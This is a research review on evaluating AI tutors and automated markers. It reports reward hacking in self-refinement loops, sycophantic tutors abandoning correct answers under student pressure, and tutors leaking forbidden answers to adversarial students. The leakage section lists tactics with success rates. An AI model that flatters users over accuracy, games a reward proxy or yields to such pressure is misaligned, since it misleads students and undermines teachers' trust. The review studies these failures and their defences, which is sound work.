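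Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested a version of this loop without a student. One model acted as both author and judge, rewriting 23 college application essays five times each. Three people scored each version on the same rubric without seeing the conversation behind it, and nobody scored more than one version of the same essay. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores stalled and then fell. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and both models are now old.

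When GPT-3.5 scored each essay without the earlier drafts and feedback, its scores stayed close to the human scores, so using one model for both jobs does not by itself explain the gap. The gap also became statistically insignificant when author and judge were given different amounts of the history. A school that uses one model for coaching and marking should therefore at least withhold the coaching conversation when the model marks the work.

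Hiding the history from the marker may not be enough, because a marker can still recognise familiar writing. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini clearly favoured solutions by OpenAI models, although its marks on mathematics proofs were the closest to those of human markers. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reviews research in which model-based markers rated GPT's text above human writing. The risk is greatest when the coach supplies sentences that the student pastes in.

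A small classroom study shows how a rising average score can overstate students' gains. In *The Brand War*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) let 29 students of English in Taiwan request up to five scores from GPT-4.1 while they wrote a story. GPT-4.1 scored content, mechanics and structure but made no suggestions. The average score rose from 65.6 on the first request to 81.3 on the fifth, but 19 students made a first request and only three made a fifth. The average gain among the 19 was 3.7 points, or about 6.4 without the eight who requested only one score and so could not show a gain.

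The instructor's marks for the final stories averaged 76.9 for students who had used GPT-4.1 and 70.4 for those who hadn't. Chance could explain the difference, and students chose for themselves whether to use the model. Users' last GPT-4.1 scores correlated well with the instructor's marks (0.72), which Huang and colleagues treat as strong support for the scoring. The correlation means that the scores and marks ranked students similarly at the end. The instructor would have had to mark the first drafts too to find out whether the gains were real.

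### Training a model to give better feedback

A developer can also reward the feedback itself. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, trained three scoring models on human ratings of 1,920 pieces of feedback. One scores whether the feedback addresses the story's biggest problem, another whether it is specific to the story, and the third whether following it would improve the story. The reward is the average of the three scores.

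The score for whether feedback addresses the biggest problem is the least reliable, with a correlation of 0.54 with human ratings, compared with 0.87 for specificity. Averaging the scores also lets feedback that misses the main fault make up for it on other criteria. Under a similar reward, advice to set out the 2/7 calculation in steps could score 1 for being specific, 1 for improving the text and 0 for priority, an average of 0.67. Human and model judges preferred the trained models' feedback to feedback from strong baselines, but Stahl and colleagues deliberately evaluated the feedback and not what writers did with it.

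Rewarding a model only for accurate marks can make its feedback worse. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write feedback on an essay and then score it. They rewarded the first version only for matching the human score. On one essay question, its agreement with human scores (kappa) rose from 0.05 to above 0.83, while the quality of its feedback, judged against a checklist, rose from 0.64 to 0.70 and then fell to 0.43. They suggest that the model first used the feedback to reason towards a score, and that the feedback deteriorated once the model could predict scores without it.

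Adding the checklist to the reward kept feedback quality at 0.87 on that question and barely changed scoring accuracy. Across 240 essays, two human evaluators preferred this model's feedback to the untrained model's 65% of the time and to the first version's 96%. The evaluators were engineers, not teachers, and the feedback still contained some inexact quotations and wrong corrections.

Nair, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Loop*, came closer to rewarding the student's next attempt. A simulated student revised an economics essay after reading the feedback, GPT-4 scored the revision, and training favoured the feedback that led to the best one. Because the feedback model might learn to exploit the simulator used in training, they tested it mainly with a different one. But in a check of ten essays, the simulators made fewer of the requested changes than real students did. At its most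 variable setting, the training simulator also made about four unrequested changes per essay, and the feedback can earn credit for those too. *FeedEval* (2026) also used simulated revisions, and acknowledges that real students are ultimately necessary.

None of these training projects measured whether real students did better on their next attempt. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) did, in a large trial that used GPT-4o without any such training. Teaching assistants wrote feedback for 354 economics students, either alone or with suggestions from GPT-4o, and each assistant worked both ways on different assignments. A program produced the suggestions by checking each draft against the rubric and writing a comment for each item. The assistants could accept, edit or ignore them.

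Students whose assistants had the suggestions improved their drafts by 23 percentage points on average, compared with 17 for the others. But the scores came from the same kind of rubric check that had produced the suggestions. An expert who reviewed 60 essays agreed with 85% of the check's judgements, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the whole gain. That agreement doesn't rule out a bias towards drafts revised on GPT-4o's advice, because Lu and colleagues don't report it separately for each group.

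The day after the final drafts were due, students could take a quiz on the same ideas. The two groups did about equally well, and the graders did not know which feedback each student had received. The statistical comparison held the quality of the final draft constant, which would hide any learning that came through better drafts. But by the study's estimates, such learning adds less than half a percentage point. Lu and colleagues suggest that one revision gave students too little practice with each idea.

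### How testing specialists look for gaming

Blind human re-marking tests whether a rise in marks is real. The examiner mixes first and revised drafts, removes the machine's marks and any sign of which draft came first, and gives each marker only one version of a student's work, as Pan and colleagues did. If the machine's marks rise by 1.5 points and the human marks by 0.3, the other 1.2 points need explaining. The sample should be random, because the drafts that gained most will include some whose marks rose by chance. Several markers should score each draft, since Corsi and colleagues cite correlations between human markers of psychology degree work as low as 0.47.

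Human markers who use the same flawed rubric will give the same mark. In the fractions example, they too would raise it from 1 to 3. They should therefore also answer a separate question, such as whether the student understands why the parts must be the same size.

Test makers can check an automated marker with planted answers instead of waiting for students to exploit it. These can include fluent nonsense with the right keywords, as well as padded and plain versions of a correct answer, like those used to test judges of tutors. Walsh and Ivan also paired good answers with the wrong questions, and their scorer penalised these heavily. Such tests cover only the tricks that test makers have thought of, so they also look for new ones in real answers. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) describes a model trained to spot memorised templates.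 Only one annotator labelled each training answer, so some labels may be wrong.

An examiner can compare marks across groups of students to check whether they depend on who seems to be writing. Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grade story twice, changing only the description of the pupil from "White" to "Black", and the score fell from 1 out of 2 to 0. A single difference like this could be random variation rather than bias, so an examiner would repeat the comparison many times with many essays. Rewording answers, as Jadhav and colleagues did, tests for the same problem when the marker is given no information about the student. The examiner should also compare machine and human marks for each group's real work, because invented rewordings may not resemble how those students write.

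An oral or supervised follow-up tests whether the student understands the work they submitted. A teacher could ask the student who wrote the tidy answer of 2/7 whether 2/7 is more or less than 1/3, then set 2/5 + 1/4 to solve without help. Nervous students and those still learning the language may know more than they can say aloud, so a supervised written question is sometimes fairer. If time is short, the teacher can follow up with a random sample of the class, plus any student whose mark rose sharply between drafts.

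## Students who press the tutor for answers or agreement

TutorRL and EDUARDO trained with simulated students that followed the tutor's lead. Real students can also ignore a hint, demand the answer or insist that a mistake is right. A tutor that withholds the answer from a cooperative student may still give it to one who keeps asking. Rewarding tutors for student satisfaction could make them more likely to give in.

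### Pressure to give the answer

*Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) tested eight tutors on 240 school word problems. Five were general models with a tutoring prompt, and three (TutorRL-7B, MathDial-SFT and SocraticLM) had extra training as tutors. Each tutor's instructions contained the correct answer, forbade revealing it and warned that the student would beg and mislead. TutorRL-7B did not have an answer key during its own training.

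A conversation ended as soon as the tutor or the student stated the final answer, and it counted as a leak if the tutor stated it. A program searched each message for the answer's digits, and a language model then judged whether any match actually revealed the answer. The model's judgments agreed well with those of two human annotators (kappa 0.81), though on only 30 examples. This definition of a leak is much narrower than EDUARDO's, because a tutor can lay out every step and still pass if it leaves out the final number.

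Zhao and colleagues first pressed six of the tutors with fixed, handwritten messages. The tutors gave in most often, in 74% of conversations on average, when the student invented a reason why revealing the answer would be good teaching. Appeals to rapport worked in 67% and requests reworded to sound reasonable in 66%. Deliberate wrong answers, meant to provoke a correction, worked in 64%, blunt demands in 50% and displays of distress in 47%. Results varied widely between tutors. Blunt demands worked in 6% of conversations with Qwen2.5-32B and 80% with TutorRL-7B.

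The researchers also built students that respond to what the tutor says. The simplest was a 7-billion-parameter model told to extract the answer, but it tended to follow the tutor's hints and solve the problem instead, especially when the problem was easy. To get a more persistent student, they trained the same model to imitate conversations in which they had pressed a tutor with hand-written messages. These conversations covered 1,000 other problems.

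| Tutor | Prompted student solves it first | Leaks to prompted student | Leaks to fixed messages | Leaks to trained student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 10% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 14% | 75% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 75% | 4% | 46% | 70% |
| TutorRL-7B | 66% | 17% | 75% | 83% |
| MathDial-SFT | 18% | 40% | 67% | 70% |
| SocraticLM | 37% | 34% | 64% | 70% |

The study has no condition in which the student only tries to learn. The prompted student comes closest because it mostly cooperated, so the difference between its column and the last one roughly shows the effect of pressure.

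That gap arises partly because conversations end once the prompted student solves the problem, after which the tutor can no longer leak the answer. Qwen2.5-32B leaked the answer in 4% of all conversations with this student, but in 16% of those where the student did not solve the problem. The comparable figure with the trained student is 72%, so pressure still made a large difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the same adjustment gives 28% with the prompted student and 35% with the trained student, and most of the apparent effect disappears. The adjustment is crude, because the problems that the prompted student failed to solve were probably harder than average.

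TutorRL-7B leaked to the trained student about as often as Qwen2.5-7B, the model it started from. It held out longer, for 8.7 turns on average compared with 6.3, but reinforcement learning with a cooperative student had added no lasting resistance. This is unsurprising, since its training student never kept asking for the answer. (Macina and colleagues also found a leak rate of 83% for this tutor, but by coincidence: they used a cooperative student and a stricter definition.)

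Size alone did not keep a tutor from leaking answers either. Qwen2.5-72B leaked them in 80% of its conversations with the trained student. GPT-5 did so in only 4.6%, although the researchers did not count as a leak one conversation in which it told the student that the answer lay between 9 and 11. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The trained student had practised only on mathematics, but it was also effective on multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, where Qwen2.5-7B gave in 88% of the time. In programming, the tutor often started with guidance, then gave fragments of code, and finally joined them into a complete program. Each fragment may not look like a leak on its own, as with the converted fractions in 4/12 + 3/12.

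Two defences reduced leaks. In one, the tutor writes private reasoning about how to guide the student before each reply. In the other, a second model checks the reply for leaks and a third rewrites it if necessary. Against the trained student, private reasoning cut Qwen2.5-32B's leak rate from 70% to 3%, and checking cut it to 4%. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved less, from 82% to 38% with private reasoning and to 61% with checking.

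A tutor could get a perfect score on this test by refusing to help, and Zhao and colleagues left the quality of hints to later work. But with the defences in place, the prompted student still solved about as many problems as before, so the tutors had not stopped giving useful hints. The figures for checking deserve more caution, because the checker was the same judge that the study used to count leaks. Any leak it missed would reach the student and go uncounted.

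### Pressure to withdraw a correction

A student can also press for agreement. Suppose the tutor has explained why 1/3 + 1/4 is not 2/7, and the student replies, "But my notes say to add the tops and add the bottoms." A tutor that then accepts 2/7 is being sycophantic, meaning it puts agreeing with the user ahead of accuracy.

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) introduces EduFrameTrap, a benchmark that tests how tutors respond to pressure from students. In each four-message conversation, the student states a misconception, the tutor responds, the student applies pressure, and the tutor responds again. Only the last message counts towards the score. One language model wrote the 360 misconceptions, 60 in each of six subjects, and another checked them. Each misconception appears with every combination of three kinds of pressure and three levels of student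 confidence, which makes 3,240 conversations.

One kind of pressure is the context switch, in which the student defends a mistake with an advanced idea that is valid elsewhere. A student who adds 1/3 and 1/4 and gets 2/7, for example, could say, "I was taking the mediant." The mediant is the fraction obtained by adding the numerators and adding the denominators, so 2/7 is the mediant of 1/3 and 1/4, but it isn't their sum. A tutor that accepts this defense has said something true about number theory but left the misconception in place.

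Kasneci and Kasneci tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 252 of the misconceptions. Both retreated in about 14% of conversations, but under different kinds of pressure:

| Kind of pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced idea from another context | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appeal to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

The student's confidence made little difference, except that Claude gave in to advanced ideas 27% of the time when the student sounded tentative, about twice as often as when the student sounded more confident. Rates varied by subject. GPT-5.2 gave in to pleas in 29% of economics conversations, and Claude gave in to out-of-context ideas in 30% of chemistry conversations.

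The benchmark has no condition in which the student's second message is neutral, so some of the 14% may be mistakes the tutor would have made anyway.

A larger problem with the scoring is that the two models also served as the judges, and they disagreed on 12% of replies. Claude flagged 14% of each tutor's replies as retreats, while GPT-5.2 flagged 5% of Claude's and none of its own. A developer who had used GPT-5.2 as both the tutor and the only judge would have found no retreats, and training the tutor on those verdicts would not have discouraged it from retreating.

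Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed the 530 replies on which the two judges disagreed and classified 520 as retreats. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found 10 more retreats. If that share held for every reply that both judges passed, the overall rate would be about 23%, though the sample is so small that the rate could be between 19% and 29%. Raters with no stake in the argument might have classified some replies differently, since a kind correction can read much like a polite retreat.

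TUM's *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (2026) considers several objections to its position. Blunt correction can discourage a student, and a tutor may be right to follow a teacher's notation or conventions. Some would also call sycophancy a quality problem, not a safety problem. Kasneci and Kasneci reply that warmth, caution and deference are acceptable, and that a tutor fails only if it endorses or blurs a misconception it should correct. They do not claim to have shown harm to learning, and they describe the 14% as a warning sign to investigate before release, not as an estimate for classrooms.

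### How rewarding satisfaction could produce a retreat

Suppose a developer trains a tutor on students' ratings. Before training, the tutor agrees with a student who insists on 2/7 in 10% of cases. Students give agreement 4.6 out of 5 on average and correction 4.2. If all replies of one kind earn the same rating, the standard theory of this training gives

new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(β × rating gap),

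where β is how strongly training pursues the reward. With β = 3 and a gap of 0.4, the odds grow by a factor of 3.3, and the tutor now agrees 27% of the time. If students preferred correction by the same margin, the rate would fall to about 3%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Under weak training pressure, agreement with false beliefs increases if agreeing replies receive higher rewards on average than correcting ones. Under strong pressure, the average no longer reliably predicts the outcome, because a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high rewards can determine it. A tutor that almost never agrees with false beliefs at the start hardly changes, because training has few agreeing replies to reinforce.

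As a remedy, they derive a penalty on agreement with false claims that is just large enough to cancel the advantage. In the example, the penalty would be 0.4. Like the leakage penalty, it depends on a detector. This detector has to distinguish agreement from tact, and a tutor could learn to exploit its errors.

Evidence is mixed on whether ratings favour agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker pattern in three large collections of such preferences. In the collection with the largest effect, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 36% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 25%. In another, the two figures were nearly equal. The preference for agreement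 was often strongest where the user was right.

Reward models built from preferences still score agreement above correction in many cases. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, the models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several new replies, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Training a tutor on such a reward would therefore make it more likely to correct some misconceptions and more likely to agree with others, and an overall average could hide the increase in agreement.

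Students' ratings may be more biased than the ratings in these collections. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the reply, as a student rating a tutor does, because a rater who holds a misconception will mistake its correction for an error. They did not test this conjecture.

A rubric can introduce the same bias even when no students are involved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for 20 qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen because judges seemed likely to confuse them with agreement. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". They trained one small model on each rubric and another on its opposite. The models trained to show the quality agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. For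 supportiveness, the difference was 6 points. For 20 qualities picked at random, the differences went in both directions. A tutoring rubric that rewards emotional support, as PEARL's does, could carry the same risk if it is worded so that correcting a student counts as unkind.

Personal information about the student can have a larger effect than either. When the researchers placed a short profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic, but many tutors keep a profile of each student to adapt their teaching.

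Ratings may also fail to reveal sycophancy. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) had 24 students debug machine-learning models with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. With the more sycophantic one, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions and more often relied on bad advice. Yet they rated the two equally helpful, and 71% said they noticed no difference. Training a tutor on these ratings would have neither encouraged nor discouraged agreement. *Check My Work?* (2025), which measured sycophancy in a simulated educational setting, argues that the danger is greatest for students who know least, because they bring the most misconceptions for a tutor to confirm. It found smaller effects in more capable models.

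This evidence does not prove that training on satisfaction caused the retreats in EduFrameTrap. GPT-5.2 and Claude went through many kinds of training, and Kasneci and Kasneci did not compare either model with an earlier version of itself. A direct test would be to train one tutor on students' ratings and an otherwise identical one on accurate correction, then run both on the benchmark.

### What students do with hints

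Records of real use show how often ordinary students decline a tutor's help, whereas stress tests use students that researchers have built to be difficult. Neagu and colleagues report scoring 9,490 chats, although the datasets in their results add up to 9,098. Four of the nine datasets come from tutoring benchmarks. The other five record students using chatbots for their own purposes, and developers had instructed three of those chatbots to scaffold.

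The researchers had GPT-5-mini read each chat up to a given exchange and rate that exchange from 1 to 5 on two scales. One is how well the tutor scaffolds. The other is how far the student sets the direction, which they convert into a score for uptake:

uptake = (3 − rating) / 2.

Suppose the tutor asks whether 2/7 is bigger or smaller than 2/6. A student who answers "smaller" is following the tutor and gets a rating of 1, which corresponds to an uptake of +1. A student who asks "What's a common denominator?" has changed the subject and gets a 4 (−0.5). A student who rejects the question and demands a different approach gets a 5 (−1). A chat's score is the average over its exchanges.

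| Dataset | Tutor and student | Scaffolding (1 to 5) | Uptake (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | Human tutor, simulated student | 3.70 | 0.75 |
| MathTutorBench | Human tutor, real and simulated students | 3.97 | 0.80 |
| QATD2k | Human tutor, real pupils | 3.02 | 0.76 |
| PATS | Simulated tutor and student | 3.60 | 0.59 |
| CoMTA | Scaffolding chatbot, real students | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| RECIPE4U | Scaffolding chatbot, real students | 2.43 | 0.36 |
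| StemChat | Scaffolding chatbot, real students | 2.86 | 0.30 |
| StudyChat | Ordinary chatbot, real students | 1.67 | −0.02 |
| MathsChat | Ordinary chatbot, real students | 1.41 | −0.07 |

In three of the four benchmarks, uptake is about 0.75 or higher. Uptake is less than half that in RECIPE4U, where university students revise English essays, and in StemChat, from a self-study platform for science and engineering. Uptake in CoMTA, from Khan Academy, is much closer to the benchmark levels, but its compilers selected chats to show effective use.

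The real pupils in QATD2k followed their human tutors as readily as the simulated students did, so the difference between real and simulated students doesn't by itself explain why chatbot users cooperated less. Neagu and colleagues suggest that people feel accountable to a human tutor but can ignore a chatbot without social consequences. The settings also differ. In the benchmarks, the tutor opens the conversation and stays with one problem. In most of the deployed chatbots, university students chose what to ask and when to leave, and some came back after long gaps with a different topic.

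Better scaffolding was only weakly associated with more uptake. The correlation was 0.33 in RECIPE4U, 0.20 in StemChat and too small to distinguish from chance in CoMTA. In one StemChat conversation, the chatbot kept asking questions until the student explicitly demanded the answer, and then gave it. Zhao and colleagues provoked the same behaviour on purpose.

To check the scaffolding score, the researchers used 550 pairs of teacher replies that people had already labelled as better and worse. GPT-5-mini scored the better reply higher in 93.8% of pairs. To check the uptake score, two people read 282 chats and agreed with the model's scoring in 78.9% of them, although they agreed with each other only moderately. They had the most trouble telling +0.5 from +1, where most benchmark chats fall. Even if every +1 in the benchmarks should have been +0.5, the average uptake score would drop only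 to about 0.5, still above the averages for RECIPE4U and StemChat.

Both scores have quirks that matter more than these errors. A tutor that confirms a student's correct answer gets a low scaffolding score because it has stated the answer. "I don't know" counts as following the tutor, so a student who typed nothing else would get a perfect uptake score. Uptake would make a poor reward because a tutor could also raise it by asking trivially easy questions, such as the earlier one about 50 divided by 2.

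Neagu and colleagues think a student who bypasses a hint often has a different goal from the one the tutor assumes, so they do not regard low uptake as the student's failure. Someone who has been stuck for hours may need a direct answer more than another question. A student who changes the subject may have noticed a gap that the tutor missed, and asking about common denominators is sensible when you don't know what they are. Tests should therefore include more students who don't follow along, as well as information about the student's situation, such as earlier attempts and time spent.

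### Gaming the system, with a test afterwards

Older tutoring software didn't hold conversations, but students still gamed it by requesting every hint or guessing. The software's makers had designed the hints and instant feedback to help students learn, but these students used them to finish the exercise.

In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues found that this was associated with learning. They watched 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 use a program that taught scatterplots, and tested every pupil before and after. Two observers made 563 observations of 20 seconds each, watching pupils in a fixed order so that dramatic behaviour would not draw their attention.

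Gaming took up only 3% of the time, and the observers saw 24% of pupils do it at least once. *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments*, a later article, puts the share of pupils who game at 10–40% across several systems. Pupils who gamed more scored lower on the final test (correlation −0.38), and the correlation was still −0.34 after Baker and colleagues allowed for earlier test scores and general achievement. Chatting about other things took up 11% of the time, but its correlation with scores was weaker (−0.19) and could be due to chance.

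Weak pupils game more, so pupils who game should be compared with others who started at the same level. The eight pupils who gamed often averaged 8% on the first test and 44% on the second. Another 24 pupils, whom the observers never saw game, started at 7% and reached 68%. With only eight pupils in one group, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

Even a solid correlation would not show that gaming caused the lower scores. Pupils who talked to the teacher or a classmate about the work also did worse on the final test (−0.24), and few people would conclude that asking a teacher for help prevents learning. Struggling pupils probably do more of both. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* cites later research that links gaming more with frustration than with general disengagement. That research also links gaming with lower state test scores and lower college enrolment.

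Baker and colleagues could compare behaviour with test scores, but the chats that Neagu and colleagues analysed contain only what students and tutors wrote. A student who skips the question about 2/6 and gets a worked solution for 7/12 may study it or paste it into the homework, and the chat would look the same either way. A student who answers every question may have learned the method or only followed instructions. To find out, researchers would have to give the student a problem such as 2/5 + 1/4 afterwards, with the chatbot closed.

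## Trials that test students without the tutor

Researchers have now tested thousands of students with the chatbot closed. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, reviewed a collection of more than 800 papers relevant to AI in schools and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. In those studies, students did better while they had the AI, but results were mixed once they had to work without it. The collection ran to October 2025 and contained no strong trial with American schoolchildren, but at least two large ones have appeared since.

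### More practice problems solved, lower exam marks

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports one of the best-known trials, which involved nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, describes three groups. One practised with GPT Base, a plain chat interface similar to ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave students hints instead of answers. The control group had only its usual resources, such as the textbook. All three groups then took a test without AI.

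The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the control group, whose result is 100 in the table.

| Group | Practice problems solved | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Plain chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Guarded tutor | 227 | about 100 |

A school that chose by practice results would prefer the plain chatbot to no chatbot, and its students would do worse in the exam. Practice success is therefore a hackable proxy in Skalse and colleagues' sense. The guarded tutor's hints removed this harm. That tutor more than doubled the number of problems students solved in practice, but they did not do measurably better in the exam than students who had practised alone.

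### An hour of tutoring for the GRE

Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, tested a wider range of tutors. Their company, Handshake AI, recruited 2,383 adults through Handshake's own platform, most of them aged 18 to 24, and paid each $50 a session whatever their score. Each session covered either the quantitative or the verbal part of the Graduate Record Exam (GRE):

1. The student took a 27-question test and spent about five minutes going over the mistakes.
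2. For the next hour the student had an AI tutor, a human tutor or, in the control group, videos that had nothing to do with the GRE.
3. The student took a second test of the same length with different questions.

About half the students took the two tests in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty between the tests could not be mistaken for learning. The AI tutors were general-purpose models with two fairly short prompts, one for planning the lesson and one for the conversation. The human tutors had written GRE questions for testing companies or had at least five years' experience teaching for the exam.

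Students in the control group improved by 7.8 percentage points without tutoring, presumably because they had reviewed their mistakes and knew the format. Students with AI tutors improved by 12 to 16 points, so the control group's gain was roughly half to two-thirds as large. After adjustment for starting scores, students with AI tutors gained 6.15 points more than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21), or between one and two extra questions out of 27, and students with human tutors gained 7.04 points more.

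A small trial can miss a real difference, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test. It required the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap between AI and human tutors to fall within a margin of 4.09 points. The AI tutors met this standard overall, trailing by 0.58 points, with an interval from 2.18 points behind to 1.03 ahead. They also met it on the quantitative section alone. On the verbal section they trailed by 2.19 points, and the interval extended to 4.31 points behind, beyond that section's margin of 3.89. The difference between the two sections' gaps was inconclusive, so these results don't show that AI tutors are weaker at verbal work than at mathematics.

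The equivalence margin is wide enough that an AI tutor could lose 4 of the 7 points that human tutoring adds and still fall within it, although the measured interval rules out a loss that large. The data on human tutoring are also limited. They come from 140 sessions, which are not fully independent because some students shared a tutor. Overlapping tutors and students linked 102 of the sessions into a single cluster. Equivalence held when the researchers excluded everyone who had taken both sections, but a simpler analysis that ignored starting scores did not establish it in either section.

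Handshake AI funded and ran the study, though it has released the data and code for others to check. The second test came right after the hour, so nobody knows how much of the gain would have lasted a week. No group spent the hour on GRE problems without a tutor.

### Teaching scores and real gains

StudentBench is unusually useful for judging proxies because it scores the same tutors on how they teach and on how much their students improve. In a separate exercise, 51 expert tutors compared pairs of AI lesson plans and practice problems without knowing which model had written them. A program also checked every tutoring transcript against six rules drawn from research on learning. Anthropic's models did well on all three rankings, but some models with poor teaching scores produced student gains as large as the human tutors'.

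The table shows eight of the 12 AI tutors that taught both sections, with the average share of the six rules that each met.

| Tutor | Transcript rules met | Learning gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 12.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 87% | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 71% | 15.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 15.4 |
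| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 14.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66% | 12.1 |
| Human tutors | 61% | 14.9 |

Human tutors met fewer of the rules than any AI tutor, but their students gained about as much. The rules themselves partly explain the human tutors' lower scores. One gives credit when at least four of the tutor's messages contain a question mark or an invitation to respond, so asking "What do you think comes next?" four times would earn it. Another gives credit for a message of at least 140 words with signs of a worked solution, so a lecture on 1/3 + 1/4 could earn it. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that the scores favour wordier tutors and longer sessions. The human tutors were also speaking on video calls, where a turn rarely reaches 140 words. On a rule that gives credit for checking the student's reasoning, they came second only to Opus 5.

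The paper does not report a correlation between teaching scores and learning gains, but one can be calculated from its published figures. Across the 12 tutors, the rank correlation between rules met and learning gain is −0.01. The paper does report how gain correlates with cost (0.38), the number of messages students sent (0.20), and reply time (−0.01), and these correlations are also weak. With only 12 tutors, a correlation would have to reach nearly 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance.

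A result close to zero is therefore weak evidence against the rules, and it is weaker still because the gains didn't differ detectably between the 12 tutors. The tutors' gains had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and sampling error alone would produce about 1.2. Even a score that ranked the tutors' true effects perfectly would be expected to correlate with the measured gains at only about 0.4. The trial does show that a high teaching score isn't necessary for a human-level gain after one hour.

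The AI tutors may have had such similar results because they all gave students practice problems aimed at their mistakes, along with an answer key. If most of the benefit came from an hour of such practice, any tutor that kept students working would do about as well as the others, and the quality of its questions would make little difference. Without a practice-only group, StudentBench can't distinguish this from the possibility that the conversations all taught about equally well.

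Students could press a button to dispute an answer, and they disputed fewer answers from tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred (correlation 0.77). Students using GPT-5.4 mini disputed about 11% of the quantitative answers, the highest rate of any tutor, but still gained 13.0 points across both sections.

#### Correct practice as a score

One measure, the number of practice problems students got right on the first attempt, did track learning in the quantitative section. Students who got ten more right gained 5.6 more points on the unaided test, after adjustment for starting score and tutor. In the verbal section the difference was 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

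Northcutt and colleagues suspect that fast replies help explain how tutors with poor teaching scores achieved such good gains. In the quantitative section, students who got faster replies wrote more messages, and those who wrote more got more practice problems right. But the researchers' own estimates suggest that speed explains very little. A reply that took ten seconds longer was associated with 5.2 fewer student messages, ten more messages with 0.52 more correct problems, and ten more correct problems with 5.6 more points. Multiplying these estimates gives a difference of about 0.15 points for every ten seconds. The fastest tutor typically replied in 1.9 seconds and the slowest in 31, a gap that amounts to less than half a point by the same arithmetic.

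Correct practice would be an attractive reward for training a tutor because it is quick to count and correlates with real gains, but it would be easy to game. The tutor writes the problems and the answer key, and the student can ask it for help before answering. The tutor could earn more reward by setting easier problems, and correct answers would then no longer indicate learning. Even in this study, differences between students may explain the correlation, because those who learn fast get more problems right and also do better on the test.

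A trial in Taiwan offers firmer evidence that the choice of practice problems matters. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) describes how researchers gave nearly 800 high-school students a Python tutor that withheld answers. Half the students worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, the system kept adjusting the difficulty based on each student's performance and chats, and these students did better on the final exam. A benchmark that rates single replies would probably have scored the two versions alike, because both used the same tutor.

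There is less evidence that instructing tutors to teach well helps students learn. In a StudentBench pilot with 326 quantitative sessions, detailed prompts told some tutors to let students attempt a problem before giving hints and to ask for explanations. Students gained 8.9 points on average when both prompts were detailed and 14.3 when both were minimal. The difference could be chance, and in two later comparisons the detailed prompts did better, again inconclusively. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a rubric to the prompt reliably raises a tutor's score on TutorMoments, but these comparisons don't establish whether such instructions raise students' scores.

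### What hiding the test prevents

To avoid reward hacking, Northcutt and colleagues did not show the second test to any AI tutor, and they prompted the AI tutors not to speculate about its content. Human tutors did not see it either. Test writers wrote new questions for the study because the models may have been trained on old GRE questions.

Without these precautions, a tutor with access to a test question such as 2/5 + 1/4 could work through it with the student, who could then write 13/20 from memory an hour later. The tutor would be switched off during the test, but the answer would still have come from it.

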